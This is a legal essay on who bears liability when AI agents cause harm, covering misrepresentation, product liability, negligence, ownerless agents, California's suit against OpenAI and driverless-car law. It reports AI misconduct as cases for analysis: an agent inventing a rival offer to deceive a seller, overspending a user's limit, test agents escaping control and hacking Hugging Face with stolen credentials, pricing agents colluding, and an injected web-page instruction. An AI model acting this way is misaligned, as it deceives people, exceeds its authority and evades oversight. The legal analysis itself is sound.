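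The seller might argue that the user and his software should be considered together, since the user wanted a low price and the software had no record of the rival offer it mentioned. English law makes this argument difficult even when the agent is human. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent praised a bungalow without knowing that it had serious defects. The owner knew of the defects but not of what the agent had said. The buyers lost because neither man had been dishonest, and the court would not combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement to find dishonesty. The argument is even weaker when the user knows nothing of the message and the software has no mind.

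The seller has a stronger case against the deployer if the deployer's own tests had shown that the agent invents offers. The deployer would then have known that some of the agent's statements to sellers would be false. She would still have to persuade a court that this general knowledge is enough when nobody at the deployer knew of her or her laptop. It is probably enough if the deployer noticed the behavior and kept it because it got customers better prices.

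If the seller had also used an AI agent, her claim would not fail just because no human read the message. The importer's case and section 2(5) both deal with that situation. The user would still be innocent of fraud.

Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, writes that the traditional English principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency. This is true of deceit, but the Misrepresentation Act 1967 provides a remedy that requires much less. A party whose false statement led the other to make a contract must pay damages even without fraud, unless he proves that he reasonably believed the statement up to the time of the contract. If the message counts as the user's own because the AI agent was his tool, he cannot prove such a belief, since he had none about a rival offer, and the seller could recover her $200 without showing that anyone had lied.

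## "Product" and "defect"

Unlike fraud and hacking offences, which depend on what somebody knew or intended, product liability depends on the condition of a thing. If a defective kettle burns someone, the manufacturer normally has to pay even if it took every reasonable care. Product liability could therefore cover harm that an AI agent causes without human direction, if the agent is a "product" and what went wrong with it is a "defect".

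American judges developed the rule for mass-produced goods. *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944) concerned a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued in a separate opinion that the manufacturer should be liable without fault because it could anticipate such hazards and spread their cost through insurance and prices, and the waitress could not. His court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, and most other states followed. Traynor's reasons apply just as well to a company with a million software customers, but people then associated the word "product" with goods like cars and water heaters.

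### Books, charts and bail scores

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other items, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way to tangible personal property. German and Dutch courts had disagreed about electricity in theft cases.

Services are outside the definition, so a patient who receives bad advice from a doctor has to prove negligence. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that courts have sometimes classed software that provides information as a service because it does a professional's work. The argument for classing AI agents as services is strongest when a company runs its own AI and charges for the output, as many providers do. Such a company may also not have "sold" anything. Herbosch still expects courts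 to class AI agents as products, since courts have interpreted the requirement of a physical object generously. Florida has also extended strict liability to businesses that rent out goods, and a monthly subscription to an AI agent is not very different from a rental.

Courts also excluded ideas from the definition of a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to pick wild ones became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the harm came from the book's ideas, not its paper or binding. The judges feared that authors would keep useful ideas to themselves if they had to answer for every error. Other courts had held the makers of aeronautical charts strictly liable, but the Ninth Circuit considered a chart a technical tool, like a compass, and the encyclopedia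 more like a book about how to use one. It suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned software that influenced New Jersey judges' decisions by scoring the risk of releasing defendants before trial. A man released under this system allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son a few days later, and she sued the foundation that had developed it. The Third Circuit held that the system was not a product, because nobody distributed it commercially and the information and guidance it supplied were not close enough to tangible property.

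An AI agent that recommends a dose of medicine is much like the encyclopedia and the bail score. An agent that sets the dose on a hospital pump itself is closer to the compass, and perhaps a clearer case of a product, because no human reads its output before it can do harm.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Families suing social media companies tried to avoid the rule about ideas by basing their claims on the apps' features. In November 2023 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, examined the platforms feature by feature instead of deciding whether a whole platform was a product. She found several of the alleged defects, such as inadequate parental controls, comparable to defects in tangible goods. A month earlier, a state judge in Los Angeles had rejected product claims against much the same companies but let the families sue for negligence.

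In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the court applied the feature-based approach to generative AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app, and she sued the company, its founders and Google. The company argued that its app was a service.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando refused to dismiss the product claims. Florida's leading cases do not define "product", so she looked at other decisions. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida court had treated a ride-hailing app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver, who hit the plaintiff. The claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea it expressed. Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way. She classed the characters' remarks about sex and suicide as content, and the failure to check users' ages, the lack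 of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms as design. She held that the chatbot app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design, and reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

Conway also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. This part of the ruling could allow someone injured by an AI agent to sue the company that trained its model as well as the one that built the agent.

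Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending the focus on function and design to stand-alone AI systems. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* overstates the effect of one trial judge's early ruling. On Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that such early wins could give plaintiffs false hope. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested Conway's reasoning.

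Her distinction between design and content is also hard to maintain. Everything a chatbot writes results from how its developer trained it, so a lawyer can describe almost any complaint about its words as a complaint about its design. The distinction is easier to apply to an AI agent that deletes files or switches off a machine, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone believing an idea.

By November 2026, American courts had still not agreed on what counts as a product. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) carries the abstract of an article by law professor Mindy Duffourc, who reports that an online gambling app was classified as a product in one state but not in another.

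### Legislatures and the word "software"

The European Union's 1985 directive on product liability defined products as movable things and electricity. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), an Austrian newspaper column had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the physical paper.

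The replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), names software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. Information alone is still not a product, so the horseradish column would still be excluded. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. According to the European Parliament, the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If an AI agent is launched in 2025 and rebuilt in 2027, the parties may dispute which rules apply.

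The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the old directive and defines a product as "any goods or electricity". In the English case *St Albans v ICL* (1996), which concerned a council's faulty program for local tax, Sir Iain Glidewell thought that a disk carrying a faulty program was defective goods but that the program alone was not goods. The supplier's employee had loaded the program and taken the disk away, so on that view the council had received no goods. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "goods" more widely in rules on sales agents, to include downloaded software with a perpetual licence.

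In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges whose statements do not bind the courts, took the view that strict liability under the 1987 Act typically applies only to AI embedded in a tangible product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) adds that most chatbots and generative AI tools would therefore fall outside the Act, leaving an injured person to prove negligence. The taskforce's earlier draft had given a CD-ROM as an example of a tangible product, according to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*. The same program could thus be covered on a disc but not as a download, much as *The Times* was a newspaper on paper but not on a tablet. The tax rules in *News Corp* had to be read strictly, but it is hard to see why someone's protection from injury should depend on how the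 software was delivered.

Parliament may remove the distinction. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation running from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, proposes a definition of "product" that includes software and AI systems however suppliers deliver them. The definition would also include design features of social media platforms, the subject of the American lawsuits. The Commission plans to make final recommendations in late 2027. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British government intends to build on this work in a separate consultation about who should be liable for cyber breaches.

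### When is an AI agent defective?

Suppose a man who is going away in January tells the AI agent that runs his home to keep the heating bill as low as possible. The agent turns the heating off. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins his floors and his downstairs neighbour's ceiling.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most people would expect a heating system to protect the pipes, so the man has a good case. The test works less well for tasks that consumers have no experience with. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court restricted it to cases in which people know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect. Few people have such expectations about, say, how an AI agent should manage a company's network during an attack.

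Under the Restatement's risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission made the product not reasonably safe. Suppose the agent has 100,000 users, and a minimum temperature of 5°C would cost each of them $2 a year in fuel and inconvenience, or $200,000 in total. If it would prevent 50 floods a year costing $10,000 each, it would save $500,000, so leaving it out looks like a defect. Requiring the agent to ask before every adjustment might prevent the same floods but would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

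The European and British statutes define a defect by the level of safety people are entitled to expect, which may be higher or lower than the level they actually expect. English judges have disagreed about whether this includes weighing risks and benefits. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when no test could identify the infected blood. Mr Justice Burton held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, whether or not the risk was avoidable. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, Mr Justice Hickinbottom thought a court could consider a design's benefits and whether the risk was avoidable. Burton's approach would be severe for developers of AI agents, who know that their products sometimes fail but can't predict when. The Law Commission proposes a clearer framework.

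American law also recognises manufacturing defects, in which one item, such as a cracked bottle, departs from its intended design. The injured person doesn't have to show that a safer design existed. Copies of a program are normally identical, so this category seems to rarely apply to software, but Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. That is convincing if the data fell short of the developer's own specification, for instance because someone mislabelled thousands of examples. If the developer deliberately chose narrow data, the choice looks more like part of the design.

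### Instructions, updates and safer designs

The developer would reply that the man asked for the lowest possible bill. But a product has to be reasonably safe for foreseeable uses, and people buy AI agents partly so they can give vague instructions. The reply would be stronger if the agent had warned him about the pipes and he had told it to turn off the heating anyway. A court could then find no defect, or reduce his compensation because of his own carelessness. His carelessness would not reduce the downstairs neighbour's compensation in the same way, because she gave no instruction, but a finding of no defect would defeat her claim too.

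An outsider might instead have hidden an instruction in a web page that the agent read. The EU directive lists cybersecurity requirements among the factors a court considers when deciding whether a product is defective. It does not reduce the manufacturer's liability merely because an outsider contributed to the harm. The man would still have to show that the agent was less secure than people were entitled to expect.

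Timing is another difficulty, because the traditional test is whether the product was defective when it left the manufacturer. An AI agent may have protected the pipes last winter but stopped after an update, or after saving a note that its user cares most about money. APIL, an association of lawyers who act for injured people, criticised the taskforce's draft for expecting AI to cause no complications in product cases. APIL's concerns included updates after sale and when the time limit for claims begins.

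Under the EU directive, if the manufacturer keeps control of a product after sale, for example by sending updates, the court can consider the product's safety up to the time that control ends. The court must also consider the effect of any ability to learn after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so unpredictability is a poor defence. However, a product does not become defective merely because the manufacturer later releases a better one, such as a model that makes fewer mistakes.

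Courts will also have to decide what to compare an AI agent's safety with. A developer might show that its agent causes fewer floods than human caretakers do. Herbosch argues that outperforming humans should not excuse developers from making reasonably available improvements. This fits the risk-utility test, which compares one design with another. Competing products can be evidence of what was feasible. Some AI agents already stop for approval at risky steps, so a developer could hardly claim that such a pause was impossible. It could still argue that users who see too many requests approve them without reading.

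One bad result does not prove that a safer design would have prevented it, because an AI agent may respond differently each time it gets the same instruction. Experts could run the heating task a thousand times with the temperature limit and a thousand times without it, and compare how often the house freezes, but few householders could pay for this. The EU directive lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The Law Commission also proposes a presumption for exceptional cases.

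Duffourc's more basic objection, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, is that AI products have "behavior" rather than the static condition of traditional goods, and that the law can hold people but not products to standards of behaviour. She proposes a new category of "risk management defects". If this means examining how well the developer controlled the risks, it would suit AI agents but look much like negligence. The risk-utility test already has that problem, because asking whether the developer omitted a reasonable safeguard is close to asking whether it was careless. Under product liability, an injured person still doesn't have to prove what anyone intended, but in design cases she sometimes has to argue about reasonable conduct.

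### Which losses count

Product liability covers the flooded floors and ceiling because they are property damage, but it excludes many other losses from AI agents, even when the software is plainly a defective product.

| | EU directive of 2024 | UK Act of 1987 | American state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is software supplied online a product? | Yes | Probably not | Courts disagree |
| Injury and damage to private property | Covered | Covered, above a small minimum for property | Covered |
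| Loss of private data | Covered | Not expressly covered; reform proposed | Unsettled |
| Purely financial loss | Not covered | Not covered | Generally not covered |

Only individuals can claim compensation under the EU directive, which does not cover property used solely for business or data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face therefore could not have used it against OpenAI for the July 2026 break-in. OpenAI was also testing the agents at the time, not supplying them to customers. The directive's preamble states that discrimination and invasions of privacy do not by themselves create liability, so the directive would not help a job applicant whom screening software had unfairly rejected.

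In the United States, the exclusion of purely financial loss comes from the economic loss rule. The Supreme Court explained the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about ships' turbines that had damaged only themselves. A buyer who gets a bad bargain can rely on contract law, which lets the parties agree on a price and on who bears the risk. Without the rule, a manufacturer could owe money to everyone whose business suffered when its product failed. This reasoning is less persuasive for a consumer who clicked through an AI company's standard terms with no real chance to negotiate about risk, but courts apply the rule to consumers as well.

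The laptop user's $2,000 is a loss of this kind. He was not hurt, none of his belongings was damaged and he lost no data. The 1987 Act covers "loss of" property as well as damage to it, but he exchanged his money for a laptop, and paying too much is a financial loss even if defective software caused it. The lack of an enforced spending limit may well be a design defect in the ordinary sense, since he had stated a limit and a simple check would have enforced it, but that would not give him a claim under any of the three regimes. If the agent had erased his family photographs while installing software on the new laptop, he could claim the cost of recovering them under the EU directive, but still not the $1,400 he had never agreed to spend.

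## Where liability gaps arise and how legislatures close them

Product liability does not cover the $1,400 that the laptop user never agreed to spend, and under American law the seller may have no claim for the $200 she gave up because of the invented rival offer. The law leaves many losses with the people who suffer them, so an uncompensated loss does not by itself show that a statute is out of date. A liability gap exists when an AI agent causes harm through conduct that would make a human liable, and no legal person is liable for that harm. The seller's $200 may be an example, since a human buyer who invented the offer would owe her the money.

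The worry is older than today's AI agents. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, thought that existing law could deal with machines that serve as somebody's instrument, but that fully autonomous machines might be different. The argument that AI agents create gaps has four premises:

1. The statute or rule requires an act or a state of mind of a person.
2. No human did the act or had the state of mind.
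3. No rule attributes the AI agent's conduct to anyone.
4. No other claim covers the loss.

If all four are true, nobody is liable.

### How often the premises hold

Most statutes place their duties on persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, writes that telling AI agents to follow the law is, for now, like telling cows or rocks to follow it. But a legislature can make a person liable for the conduct of something that is not a person. Under the UK's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, an owner commits an offence if his dog is dangerously out of control, whatever he knew or intended. In 2013, however, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man whose dog had attacked police officers after they broke down his front door. It held that an owner must have helped cause the danger by some act or omission.

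A user who tells an AI agent to break into a rival's computers has the required state of mind, and the saved prompt proves it. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have had that state of mind when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The law can attribute an AI agent's acts to someone else without treating the agent as a person. The law firm Jones Walker notes that Gervais and Nay separate an entity's legal status from the rules that assign responsibility for its acts. Contract law and the electronic-commerce statutes already treat the acts of software as those of the person using it. Attribution is harder in tort law, because its main rule for attributing one party's conduct to another is vicarious liability.

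Suppose a pharmacy's clerk carelessly sends a customer the wrong medicine, and it injures the customer's child. The pharmacy is liable for the clerk's carelessness, however well it trained and supervised her. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, no employee has been careless, so the child's lawyers would have to show that the pharmacy itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the software. Replacing the clerk with an AI agent may therefore reduce the pharmacy's liability for the same injury. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis argued in 2023 that companies should answer for the algorithms they control and benefit from much as they do for employees, but courts have not adopted that rule.

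In civil law, another claim often covers a loss that a statute does not, because negligence and contract claims do not depend on the statute's definitions. Criminal law has fewer substitutes. A negligence claim might compensate Hugging Face, but it would not serve the purpose of a hacking statute, which is to punish people who break in.

### The case that gaps are few

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce makes the fullest official argument that existing law is adequate. Its July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and concludes that AI poses no greater difficulties than earlier innovations did. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies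 in the supply chain and negligence law to govern most of the rest.

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach, and a sufficiently foreseeable loss that the breach caused. The duty is clearest for whoever deals with the victim. A radiologist owes her patient the same duty whether she examines a scan by eye or with an AI tool. The tool's developer may also owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool made errors radiologists would struggle to notice. The company that trained the general-purpose model underlying the tool probably does not, because the model has too many possible uses for the company to foresee any particular one.

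The taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has sent out updates to address risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, since it seems to penalise developers for being careful. But the firm expects the incentive to withhold updates to do little harm, because a developer that withheld a fix would be more likely to cause an injury and to lose the resulting case.

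The statement rules out vicarious liability for what an AI does by itself because, as Mishcon de Reya explains, an AI is not a legal person and so cannot itself be liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI.

The final version adds a partial substitute, the "non-delegable duty", which a party cannot discharge by giving the work to someone else. Hospitals owe one to their patients and employers owe one to their staff. A hospital trust could therefore be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it had taken all reasonable care, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. This closes the gap for the hospital's patients but might not help the child who swallowed the wrong medicine, because she had no earlier relationship with the pharmacy.

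The statement does not bind the courts, though Pinsent Masons expects it to be highly influential. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier work. In 2019, a High Court judge relied on the taskforce's newly published statement on cryptoassets when he held that bitcoin was property. Whether bitcoin is property is a single question of classification, but the new statement mostly predicts how courts will apply flexible standards to facts that have not arisen yet, so a judge cannot adopt it in the same way. It also leaves out criminal law, where the gap is clearest.

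Herbosch argues that under American tort law, developers have a duty to make reliable software and to tell deployers how to use it safely. Many scholars object that nobody can foresee what an AI agent will do, but Herbosch answers that negligence requires only the category of harm to be foreseeable. For example, the developer of an AI agent that controls heating can foresee frozen pipes without foreseeing what would lead the agent to turn off the boiler.

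Under one proposal, courts would decide whether a deployer was careless by using the Learned Hand test, which weighs a precaution's cost against its benefit, much as the risk-utility test does for products. Suppose a deployer could have staff check unusual purchases for $3 each, and one in 200 of those purchases is a mistake that costs $1,400. Without the check, the expected loss is $7 per unusual purchase, which is more than the $3 the check costs, so leaving it out looks careless.

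A careless deployer is liable in negligence only if it owed a duty of care, and Herbosch accepts that deployers have no general duty. They owe one when they create a risk of physical harm, or when a relationship, such as doctor and patient, requires it. Negligence law also often excludes purely financial loss, which AI agents can easily cause. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a report that OpenAI's agent Operator spent somebody's money without authorization.

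Herbosch does not think the present rules are good enough, either. He would make developers strictly liable for most harm, because an AI agent can behave as a careless employee would even when every human involved took reasonable care. Negligence law then gives the victim nothing, so the victim bears the whole cost, a problem the optimistic view leaves out. Herbosch would make exceptions where a deployer knowingly took the risk or where the public shares the benefits. In the second case, insurance schemes or public money could cover part of the cost.

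### Unforeseen conduct and several causes

Herbosch limits his answer on foreseeability to AI that performs specific tasks, such as reading scans or driving. He accepts that it might fail for more general systems whose behaviour falls outside any category. He published the article in April 2025, and people now give a single AI agent tasks as different as shopping and testing software for weaknesses. The taskforce also acknowledges that, unless tort law develops, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable when agents are highly autonomous or when several work together.

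Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe there is a gap in attributing what AI agents do, but they reject unpredictability as a defence. Companies have published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and did irreversible damage, so a deployer should know that such harm can happen. On this view, each published incident makes the next similar one easier to foresee. Foreseeability helps a victim less when the victim is a stranger to the deployer, because a court must also find that the deployer owed that stranger a duty.

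Causation can defeat a claim even when harm was foreseeable and somebody was careless. Suppose a properly tested heating agent would flood 6 in every 10,000 homes each year, but poor testing by the developer raises that to 10. Each of the 10 owners can show only a 40 per cent chance that poor testing caused their flood. The usual standard of proof is more likely than not, so all 10 lose. If each flood costs $10,000, the developer pays nothing for the four floods and $40,000 of damage its carelessness caused.

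Courts have ways around this problem but have mostly limited them to injury and illness. Herbosch describes American medical cases in which a patient recovers damages for a lost chance of a better outcome. A similar rule would give each homeowner $4,000, so the developer would pay for exactly the damage it caused. English courts have accepted proof that a defendant materially increased the risk of an illness when science could not identify its cause. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce notes an argument that this rule should not be limited to personal injury. The taskforce also suggests that courts could view a claimant's evidence more generously if the defendant failed to keep records.

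Blycha and colleagues raise the possibility that AI agents belonging to different organisations might cooperate in something unlawful, such as fixing prices. The main American statute on price-fixing, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. If the pricing agents of two petrol stations exchange messages and agree not to undercut each other, the stations' owners may never have agreed to anything. Customers would have no obvious negligence claim, because they lost only money and a petrol station owes them no duty of care about its prices.

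This case nearly satisfies all four premises. A court could prevent the gap in a civil case by treating the agents' exchange as the stations' own, as the law already does when software makes a contract. Imprisoning an owner for a conspiracy he knew nothing about would be much harder to justify.

### AI agents without a traceable owner

Every claim considered so far needs a defendant whom the victim can find. *Charter of the AI Forest*, a forthcoming article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), describes two situations in which the victim cannot find one. The person behind an AI agent may be hidden, or there may be no such person. The second situation is more serious because better investigation would not help.

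Boddy and colleagues base their proposal on medieval English forest law, which dealt with dogs according to how dangerous they were and how closely they belonged to an owner. A Pomeranian is at one extreme and a wolf at the other. An AI agent with an owner would carry a "digital collar", an identifier that shows what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. An agent with no identifiable owner would have to form a kind of company, with assets or insurance to pay for harm, before it could use the open network. They think such agents might choose to form these companies to get access.

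*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, begins with the difficulty of identifying which AI caused a harm. Copies of an AI agent can work together under one name and disappear when the task ends, so a victim may be unable to connect an act with either a human or a lasting piece of software. The paper proposes the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and humans own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains that an A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and that a public record would show its owners. The proposal relies on AI agents' need for resources, above all computing power, because a court can seize resources they hold through an A-corp.

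Both proposals depend on denying resources to unregistered AI agents, which may be difficult. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials. Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. An agent running on hijacked home computers could operate without registering under either proposal. Registration would still help with the much larger number of agents whose owners want to do business, since a bank or shop could refuse to deal with unregistered ones.

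In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on motor insurers to compensate people injured by untraced drivers. A similar levy on AI developers could compensate victims of ownerless agents. Careful developers would share the cost of other people's mistakes, as careful motorists already do.

The danger lies mostly in the future. Boddy and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as a warning, but those agents had an operator, which Hugging Face contacted within days.

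### California's complaint against OpenAI

Claimants can avoid some narrow definitions by relying on broad standards of conduct. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, neither of which mentions computers.

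The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could carry out cyberattacks, yet removed their safeguards for testing, used an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint calls the attack "OpenAI's", but its claims concern how the company ran its tests and what it told the public about them, so they do not depend on attributing each step of the attack to OpenAI. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

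The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are "unlawful", "unfair" or "fraudulent". A practice is "unlawful" if it violates another law, so if the state relied on a hacking statute, it would have to prove the intent that statute requires. The state would not need to prove that intent to show that a practice is "unfair" or "fraudulent". A practice can be "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody meant to deceive.

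Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares, and California's definition dates from 1872. The closest precedent is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes. But the court required proof that the companies had actually known of the danger. California would probably argue that OpenAI knew what its models could do, while OpenAI could answer that it did not know they would escape. Courts elsewhere have resisted such uses of nuisance law. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it did not want nuisance law to replace regulation.

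OpenAI's response so far concerns its conduct more than the law. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's detailed published reports, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes a statement that OpenAI had also notified affected organisations.

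The Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages, so Hugging Face would need its own lawsuit to recover its losses from the attack. The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money improperly obtained, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if a court counted misleading statements instead. In a case about pelvic implants, California courts counted deceptive communications separately and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million.

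Other states use similar standards. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts in a complaint Florida filed in June over ChatGPT. Four allege deceptive or unfair practices, two negligence, two product liability, one fraudulent misrepresentation and one public nuisance. Only the fraud count necessarily requires proof that somebody knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

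Broad standards give companies little advance guidance. A developer cannot tell from the word "unfair" how securely it must isolate a test. A court order might specify this, but it would bind only OpenAI, so the company's complaint about being singled out has some merit.

### Who is the "driver"?

Road traffic law has the longest experience with software replacing a human actor. In November 2015, Google asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how federal safety standards would apply to a car it had designed without a steering wheel or pedals. The regulations defined a driver as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control. In a letter of 4 February 2016, the agency said that, since no occupant could drive the car, it was more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", and it agreed to treat Google's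 self-driving system as the driver.

This reading went well beyond the definition, which describes someone seated, but it did little harm because the standards impose duties on manufacturers, regardless of who or what counts as the "driver". Google therefore remained responsible for the car. In these standards, "driver" mainly helps specify where controls and displays must go and who must be able to use them.

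The letter could not solve every problem, however, because one standard required a foot-operated brake, and NHTSA could not interpret that requirement to fit a car driven by software. The agency told Google that it would need an exemption from some standards or a formal change to them. In 2022, six years later, NHTSA adapted its rules on protecting occupants in a crash to cars without manual controls.

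Traffic offences are different because there must be somebody to punish. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn. There was no driver to ticket, and state law at the time did not let police ticket the company for a moving violation. A human driver would have been fined, so this was a gap in liability, though a small one. California had already passed a law to close it, and since July 2026 officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

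States differ on whom the law treats as the operator of a driverless car. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator when assessing compliance with traffic law, even if the owner is not in the car. Florida's 2019 law treats the system itself as the operator. Florida's wording more accurately describes what drives the car, but Texas's is more useful to police because it names someone who can pay a fine. Florida partly makes up for this by requiring driverless taxi networks to carry at least $1 million in liability insurance.

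The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids stretching the word "driver" and creates new roles:

- The "authorised self-driving entity" is the company that puts a vehicle forward for approval and takes responsibility for how it drives.
- The "user-in-charge" is a person in a position to take control while the car drives itself. She is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, but must take over when it properly asks her to.
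- The licensed "operator" oversees journeys on which nobody in the car has that role.

The Act broadly shifts liability from the human occupant to manufacturers or software developers, as the think tank interface describes, but the company does not become the driver and cannot commit dangerous driving on the software's behalf. Regulators can instead fine it, order it to make changes or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false information about safety or withholds what it should disclose, with heavier penalties if this leads to a death. No human would have the state of mind required for the driving offence, so Parliament replaced it with a disclosure offence that a human can have the state of mind to commit.

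Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for injuries and most property damage. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

This combination closes nearly every gap for cars, which have number plates and compulsory insurance and can hurt people in fairly few ways. Most AI agents lack these features. An agent that shops, writes and runs code has no equivalent of a number plate, and an insurer would struggle to price the risk of everything it might do. The British approach would therefore suit particular uses of AI agents better than AI agents in general. For example, a legislature could require a named, insured company to be responsible for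 every agent that makes payments.

### Removing a defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much shorter and covers all AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

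The statute does not create a claim or supply a missing element of one. If the seller in California sues the laptop user for deceit, the user cannot defend himself by arguing that his AI agent acted on its own. But the seller must still prove fraud, and the user had never heard of the rival offer. The pharmacy, too, could still show that it had tested and supervised its software carefully.

The argument that AB 316 forbids is also hard to distinguish from the ones it permits. A developer can present evidence that nobody could have predicted what its agent did, because that bears on foreseeability, but it cannot treat the agent's independence as a complete defense. The statute therefore counters the premise that no rule attributes an AI agent's conduct to anyone, but only when a defendant uses the agent's autonomy as an excuse, and companies rarely rely on that excuse alone.

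Changing the burden of proof would help victims more. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have required courts, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did. This would have helped the 10 flooded homeowners, since the developer would have had to disprove causation. Mishcon de Reya notes that the EU has dropped the proposal.

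The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. American courts disagree about whether AI systems are products, and the act would settle that question, but claimants would still have to prove what was wrong with the system.

### Judicial stretching and new legislation

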